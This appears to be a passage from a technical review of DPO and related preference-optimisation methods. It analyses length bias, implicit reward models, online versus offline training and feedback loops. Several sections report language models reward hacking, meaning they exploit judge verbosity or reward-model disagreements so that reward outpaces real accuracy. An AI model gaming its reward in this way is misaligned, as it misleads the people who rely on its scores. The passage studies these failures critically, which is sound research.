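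GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so part of ordinary DPO's early gain may come from verbosity. Later the answers kept getting longer, but the win rate did not rise, so either the extra length no longer helped or the answers were getting worse in other ways.

Park and colleagues also checked how the implicit reward depends on length. They found little or no correlation on the recorded responses, but on the trained models' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward, including in models trained with the penalty. They conclude that the length bias appears when the implicit reward extrapolates beyond its training data.

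But part of this correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. It is β times a sum of log-ratios, one per token. When the model itself generates the answer, the average of each log-ratio is a KL divergence, which is positive. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the model is not biased towards length. Suppose answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and the model's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.05 nats per token. If the log-ratios vary independently and the change is small, each has a variance of about twice its mean, and length explains about 38% of the variance in the implicit reward.

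Rafailov and colleagues ran the same kind of regression for three model sizes and many checkpoints. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more under tighter KL budgets, which keep models closer to the reference model. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature available. The built-in correlation could explain the effect of size, since the smallest model drifted furthest, but not the effect of the KL budget, because it would make length matter more as a model moves away from the reference model.

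The length penalty worked less well on the summaries. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalised models had better length-corrected win rates but did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the penalty may even have made over-optimisation worse. The favourable dialogue result came from a single value of β, so it may depend on that value as well as on the task.

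The penalty also did poorly in *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024). On AlpacaEval 2, models trained with it had length-corrected win rates 3.9 to 7.5 points below those of DPO models in three of four Llama-3-8B setups, and equal in the fourth. Correcting for length helped the penalised models less than the DPO models in all four setups, which suggests that the penalty hadn't made their answers shorter.

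Verbosity may not come from the data alone. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified likelihood shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance. If so, a model could give long answers without having learned from people's choices that length is good.

### What loss and ranking accuracy fail to predict

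People who monitor a DPO run usually watch the loss and how accurately the implicit reward ranks pairs. Rafailov and colleagues compared both with the win rate. Under DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. Under IPO there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did, whereas in pretraining a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

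Neither number can therefore show when to stop a run or which checkpoint to keep. Those decisions require sampling answers and having an independent judge assess them. Recording the answers' average length helps to show whether an apparent gain comes mostly from verbosity.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to rank responses accurately without learning to generate correct ones. In one experiment, each prompt described a graph, and each response listed the graph's vertices in some order. The preferred order formed a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every vertex once, and the dispreferred order did not. After training, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model generated no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

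Razin and colleagues also prove in general that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). At δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. If the reference model gives correct responses a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, the trained model can rank responses perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one.

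### Implicit and explicit reward models

If DPO's implicit reward scores new responses inaccurately, a separately trained, explicit reward model might score them better. An explicit reward model computes its score as a linear function of the hidden state at the end of the response. It can start from the same language model as DPO and train on the same pairs. Razin and colleagues cite several studies, including Lin and colleagues (2024), that found implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones.

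One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment contradicts this. The implicit reward model did not learn to generate any correct responses, but it still slightly outperformed the explicit one, which scored 98.0%.

Razin and colleagues argue instead that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 50% and "No" 10%, and is trained to prefer "Yes". With the hidden states held fixed, a small step of size c raises the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.6c and lowers that of "No" by 1.4c. The log-probability of every other token, including "Sure" and "Never", falls by 0.4c, so the step gives the implicit reward no information about which of those two is the better answer. An explicit reward model learns a direction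 in the space of hidden states, so if "Sure" is close to "Yes" in that space, the reward for "Sure" rises too.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses and fixed hidden states, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

They then trained four small models on handwritten expressions of agreement and disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards remained perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is much worse than the theorem's 50%, so the theorem's simplified setting can't explain the reversal. Their analysis of longer responses allows for it, because raising the reward of one wording can lower that of another with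 the same meaning.

The difference was less extreme with ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit rewards were usually more accurate than implicit ones on the test set and on versions of it that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On maths and code, implicit rewards did as well or better, so their weakness is mainly with new wording rather than new subjects.

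The missing upper limit on the margin can't explain this gap, because explicit reward models are trained to minimise the same loss. In the theorem, training drives both losses to zero, but only the implicit reward fails on new tokens. A model could exploit wording that is correlated with preferred responses but isn't the reason they are preferred. But these tests measure how well a model ranks given responses, not whether it fills its own answers with favoured words.

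### Two types of error from sparse data

Rashidinejad and Tian use the term reward hacking for two types of error that begin when a response the data barely cover wins or loses a comparison by chance. In Type I, a poor response wins, and training makes it too likely. In Type II, a good response loses, and training makes it too unlikely.

They prove that DPO suffers from both types in problems with only three responses, A, B and C. Each of N comparisons has a 1/N chance of being between A and C, and is otherwise between A and B. The probability that C appears exactly once is at least 1/e, or 37%, for any N of 2 or more. In the Type I cases, C's true reward is 1 below A's, so under the Bradley–Terry model C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. The chance that C appears only once and is wrongly labelled the winner is therefore at least about one in ten, however large the data set.

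Every response has a logit between 0 and 1. The proof gives the best logits for A and B, so DPO only has to set the logit for C. The misleading label pushes that logit to the wrong end of the range, and the table shows the average true reward when this happens.

| Case | True rewards of A, B, C | Before training | After DPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, uniform start | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
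| Type I, good start | 1, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Type II | 0, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

In the first case, DPO improves on its starting point only because the proof supplies the right logits for A and B. In the other two cases, the model starts out as good as possible and training makes it worse.

When logits are between 0 and 1, no log-ratio gap can exceed 2 nats, so none of these failures requires an unlimited gap. IPO also fails in the first case, and it fails in the Type II case when τ is at most 1. χPO fails in the second case when β is at most 1/3. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that the reference model generated the data.

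The proofs assume that training fully minimises the loss, but one misleading pair among 60,000 has little influence when training uses it only once. Both types are overfitting to chance labels, made worse by poor coverage, and neither involves exploiting a feature.

### Labels that give way

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each type. For Type I, their method POWER compares length-normalised log-probabilities, as SimPO does, and adds a supervised loss on the preferred responses. With enough weight on that loss, POWER finds the best policy in both Type I cases, but it still fails in the Type II case.

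For Type II, they let the labels change during training. Let d be the difference between the logits of the two responses in a pair, μ the share of comparisons that involve this pair, and l its label, which starts at 1. If every recorded choice favours the same response, each step makes two updates:

$$d \leftarrow d+\eta\mu\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad l \leftarrow l-\gamma\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big)$$

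Here η is the learning rate and γ sets how quickly the label gives way. The first update moves the model towards the label, and the second moves the label towards the model's own prediction. Training on the pair stops when they meet. Adding up the steps gives

$$d = d_0+\frac{\eta\mu}{\gamma}\,(1-l)$$

where d₀ is the starting value of d. Take a pair that starts at d = 0, where the model predicts an even split. If ημ/γ is 0.1, as for a rarely compared pair, d stops at about 0.05 and the prediction only reaches 51%. If the ratio is 100, d reaches about 3.4 and the prediction 97%. The gradient on a poorly covered pair thus vanishes before the model has moved far. The changing label also gives a unanimous pair a finite stopping point, which DPO lacks.

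But nearly every pair in a language model's training data occurs only once, so we can't use the number of comparisons to tell which pairs are trustworthy. Similar pairs might provide coverage for one another through shared parameters, but the theorem doesn't extend to that case.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the combined method, POWER-DL, on Llama-3-8B. They used about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and about 61,000 from UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they used either the existing responses or new ones sampled from the starting model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by win rates on Arena-Hard.

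| Data | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5% / 10.0% | 29.6% / 19.0% | 31.5% / 21.5% |
| HelpSteer2, sampled responses | 40.9% / 29.6% | 43.5% / 31.5% | 47.2% / 34.8% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5% / 13.3% | 23.7% / 16.0% | 27.0% / 17.3% |
| UltraFeedback, sampled responses | 44.2% / 38.4% | 46.9% / 38.0% | 49.0% / 41.5% |

The largest gains over DPO, 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, come from the first row. In the other rows, the gains are 4.5 to 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 to 5.2 on Arena-Hard. POWER without dynamic labels accounts for most of the improvement in the first row. The labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 across the four setups.

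These results don't establish that preventing the two types of error caused the gains. SimPO, which also normalises for length, scored 25.4% on AlpacaEval 2 in the first setup, about halfway between DPO and POWER-DL. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was slightly smaller with existing responses than with sampled ones, although Rashidinejad and Tian expect larger gains with existing responses because these match the starting model less closely.

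### Whether "hacking" is the right word

Park and colleagues address the objection that DPO has no separate reward to exploit. They argue that the trained model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so any exploitation by the model must come from that reward. Rafailov and colleagues also link the model's behaviour outside the data to how its implicit reward behaves there.

This reply is too general. Every model is optimal for the implicit reward computed from its own probabilities, even one with randomly scrambled weights. The equivalence therefore doesn't show whether a model is exploiting a feature or is simply broken.

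Calling a decline reward hacking explains it only when we can identify the feature the model overproduced. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, that feature is length. The model's responses were far longer than those in the data, and penalising length let the win rate keep rising. No one has identified such a feature behind the infeasible strings in Chen and colleagues' experiment, or behind the decline that remained on the summaries after the length penalty.

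## Whether fresh samples or a tighter constraint prevent it

Labelling the model's own new responses and training on them with the same loss should help if DPO goes wrong because its data don't cover the responses that the trained model comes to produce. It should help less if the fault lies in the loss. Since 2024, researchers have compared training on fixed data with training on fresh samples, and fresh samples usually help a lot. But they need a labeller, usually another model, whose errors training can exploit.

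### How online and iterative DPO work

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe a simple form of online DPO. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed list.
2. Sample two responses from the current model.
3. Ask a labeller, here a larger language model, which response is better.
4. Take one DPO step on the resulting pair.

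The gradient treats the sampled responses and the label as fixed, so the update is the same as in ordinary DPO. In iterative DPO, the model answers many prompts and a labeller compares the answers before the model trains on the whole set. The updated model then generates the next set of answers. The reference model can stay fixed or be replaced by the latest version after each round.

Each round adds evidence about the responses the model has become likely to give. In the earlier four-response example, DPO at β = 0.1 gave a bad, unseen response 94% of the probability. About 11% of pairs sampled from that model would compare the bad response with a different one, usually y₀, which people prefer to the bad response 62% of the time. A few hundred new pairs would therefore reveal the mistake.

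Fresh sampling also weakens the push towards ever-larger margins. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the labeller always prefers the first. Once the model gives the preferred response 99% of the time, only about 2% of sampled pairs contain both responses, so few pairs are left to widen the gap. An improvement from fresh sampling therefore doesn't prove that missing coverage was the only problem.

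### The first comparisons

Guo and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used a large version as the labeller. On the Reddit summaries, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising. At 128 pairs per step, 3,500 steps are almost five passes through a data set of 92,000 pairs. The drop could be ordinary overfitting from repetition, which online training avoids because it keeps generating new pairs.

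They then picked the best online and offline models and asked people to compare them.

| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

IPO and SLiC gained at least as much from fresh samples as DPO did, although both limit the margin. But the settings used made those limits very different. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5 nats, while SLiC's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, up to 500.

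The comparison changed the labeller as well as the responses. People had labelled the offline pairs, while PaLM 2 labelled the online ones, so some of the gain may come from learning a larger model's preferences.

### The same preferences with different samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed that difference by starting both methods from the same information about preferences. They relabelled four public data sets with a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, used in place of people. The offline models trained directly on these labels. For online training, they fitted a proxy preference model of 770 million parameters to the same labels, then used the proxy to judge new responses.

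They also compared models at equal KL divergence, unlike the comparisons of DPO and IPO in the earlier sections. On all four data sets, performance under both online and offline training rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed configuration, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

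All these runs used IPO, which has a finite target gap, so an unlimited margin can't explain either the decline or online training's advantage.

Tang and colleagues next tested whether coverage explains the advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. The shuffled data had the same coverage as the online run, but the new model did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way, except on one data set of chatbot comparisons. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling lowered performance considerably. Training on responses evidently works better while the model is still likely to produce them.

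The loss seems to matter too. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that supervised training never trains the model to make a response less likely. IPO and DPO do, which can set off the squeezing effect described earlier. The gap between shuffled and online data also narrowed with larger models on two of three tasks.

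High-quality responses alone didn't help much. An offline model trained on pairs from the final online model, whose responses were far better than its own, improved only slightly. Data worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

A proxy trained on the same labels adds no new facts about what people want, but it may generalise better from those labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that passing data through a learned model can't increase the information in the data, and proposes using the explicit preference model's probabilities to improve offline training. The proposal fits the earlier finding that explicit reward models often judge new wordings better than implicit rewards do.

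### What later work confirmed and changed

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their offline pairs came from the starting model, and the same scorer labelled the offline and online responses. They varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses to match the model in training. For maths, a program checked the final answers. For chat, a reward model ranked the responses, and a version of GPT-4 judged the results below. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that favours responses that score above their group's average.

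| Training | Maths (Math500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

The maths results are the most useful for identifying causes. The program that checks the answers doesn't score length or style, so online DPO's five-point advantage can't come from exploiting a judge's bias. The chat gains are larger, but their size is less certain, because online DPO's lead over offline DPO on Arena-Hard fell from 23 points to 12 when GPT-4o was the judge.

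The study also found that updating the response-writing model every 100 steps worked as well for maths as updating it at every step, so the data don't have to be exactly on-policy. This agrees with the 2024 experiment, in which light shuffling did no harm.

Online training also did better outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to a protein-structure model. With 1,000 exact labels, online training reached an average similarity score of 0.71, while offline training stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every label budget. The result comes from a single protein and five seeds.

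### When the labeller fails

Online DPO needs a separate proxy, which ordinary DPO was meant to avoid. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy became less accurate on new responses during training because the model's responses drifted away from those the proxy was trained on. The online models eventually over-optimised too. Fresh samples with unreliable labels can fix some errors but introduce others.

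Online training can also quickly shift a model towards its labeller's preferences. When Guo and colleagues told their labeller to prefer short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, though the responses were still better than the starting model's. A model could learn an unintended preference in the same way.

Online training did worse in two results from 2026. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. The flat score is weak evidence for that explanation, because the score would also stay flat if online training had taught the model little.

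*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model as the labeller and gave more weight to its confident judgements. With Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the method worked better offline than online. The paper attributes this to the labeller being reliable only on responses like those in its training data. Together with the maths results, this suggests that online training helps when the labeller remains accurate on the model's new responses.

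### Rounds that reinforce themselves

Repeated rounds can cause trouble even when every preference is measured perfectly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for IPO and extends the analysis to DPO, using one prompt with a fixed set of responses. Two settings control each round. The first, λ, is the share of the sampling distribution that comes from the current model; the rest comes from a fixed source. The second, α, sets how far the reference model follows the current model, from 0 (the reference stays fixed) to 1 (the current model replaces it completely).

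In the notation used for IPO earlier, where a larger τ means a tighter constraint, each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{g_t(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where g_t(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from that round's sampling distribution. If D_t is the log-ratio gap between two responses, measured against the original reference model, then

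$$D_{t+1}=\alpha D_t+\frac{g_t(y)-g_t(y')}{\tau}$$

Over many rounds, IPO's limit of 1/τ on the gap therefore becomes 1/(τ(1 − α)). At τ = 0.1 and α = 0.9, that is 100 nats instead of 10. At α = 1, which means replacing the reference model after every round, there is no limit, so IPO loses the finite target it was designed to provide.

What happens next depends on the preferences. Suppose they form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each response beats the next with probability ½ + a. With uniform starting distributions, the even split is unstable and the model keeps oscillating around it if

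$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1$$

If a = 0.3, each response wins 80% of the time against the next. With τ = 0.1, a fixed reference and only the model's own samples, the left side is 3, so the model oscillates. Drawing half the samples from the fixed source reduces the left side to 0.75, which makes the even split stable. Raising α to 0.6 then brings it back up to 1.11.

For any preferences, the rounds settle on a single distribution from every starting point if

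$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2<1$$

where P is the table of win probabilities and the double bars denote its largest singular value after subtracting one half from each entry. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a process that violates it may still converge.

When preferences follow a consistent order, the danger is collapse onto one response. Chen, He and colleagues assume that the chance of winning grows with the distance in the ranking and that neighbouring responses differ against at least one opponent. At α = 1, all the probability then goes to the top response. If α and λ are both below 1, the top response's eventual probability is at least

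$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\lambda\delta/(2\tau(1-\alpha))\big)-1}$$

where δ measures how clearly neighbouring responses differ in comparisons with the fixed source, scaled by that source's share of the samples. With λ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the bound is useless at α = 0 but guarantees about 91% at α = 0.9.

If the labels are right, collapse concentrates the model on the best response, so the model loses variety but not quality. It concentrates the model on an error, however, if the labeller overrates a response.

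The experiments don't show how often this happens in language models. Chen, He and colleagues trained no language model, but ran the formula on 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered tables, each with four responses, built from HelpSteer ratings. They created the cycles artificially by picking a random quality criterion for each pair. Real training also stops after a few rounds and never solves a round exactly. The formulas are therefore a reason for caution about replacing the reference model, but are less useful for predicting the outcome of a particular run.

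### A tighter constraint on fresh samples

New responses can help even without labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) starts from a difference in how RLHF and DPO control the KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF maximises reward minus β times this divergence, so its optimum must score at least as well on that objective as the reference model, whose divergence is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimum can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference model. Its KL divergence is therefore at most 2R/β, or 20 nats at R = 1 and β = 0.1. Offline DPO has no such guarantee when the data don't cover every response.

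Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the recorded preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current model. If a sampled response has become much more likely than under the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability back down, without anyone having to judge whether the response is good.

Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models on the Reddit summaries for one epoch, with three seeds. The table gives means, with standard deviations for the win rates.

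| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five epochs on the summaries.

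These results support directly constraining what the model generates. But the two methods weren't compared at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so the gain may come only from staying closer to that model, as with IPO earlier.

### Conservative training before online training

A tight constraint in the offline phase might increase reward hacking later. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that models trained more conservatively with DPO did more reward hacking during subsequent online training.

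They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback at three values of β. They then trained each version online on school maths problems from GSM8K, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The reward models had been trained on UltraFeedback. True performance was the share of correct answers.

To measure hacking, Sahoo and colleagues divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values and subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. A positive difference means the reward has grown faster than the accuracy. They added up only the positive differences over the run.

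| β in offline training | Hacking score | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Their explanation is that a large β makes the model's answers less varied. The reward models' scores for these answers then differ more from one another, and online training exploits the differences.

The measurements give this explanation little support. Before online training, the three models had almost identical entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, at 0.81–0.82. The most conservative model's entropy then rose during online training instead of falling, and its answers were closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it. The proposition behind the first step states that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof shows that entropy rises with β.

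The hacking score has a more serious problem. In the run with the smallest β, the difference between the two ratios fell as low as −3 million. That could happen if the model got no answers right at the first evaluation. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting accuracy to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as a three-million-fold improvement. Almost every later difference would then be negative and add nothing to the score. The low score at β = 0.310 may therefore reflect the normalisation rather than an absence of hacking.

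The online phase also differed between the three models, because its penalty grew with β. Three values with no reported repeats can't establish a trend. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three unrelated numbers fall into increasing order one time in six. Their suggested safe limit of β = 1.08 comes from fitting a curve with three free parameters to three points, and they acknowledge that such a curve must fit exactly.

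The smallest β in this study is three times the common default of 0.1, so the study provides little evidence about the loosely constrained runs in which DPO usually deteriorates. A large β could still prepare a model poorly for online training, because a model that has learned little offline may have more room to raise its reward later, either through real improvement or through reward hacking. Testing this would require several runs at each β, the same online penalty for all of them, and separate reports of reward and accuracy.
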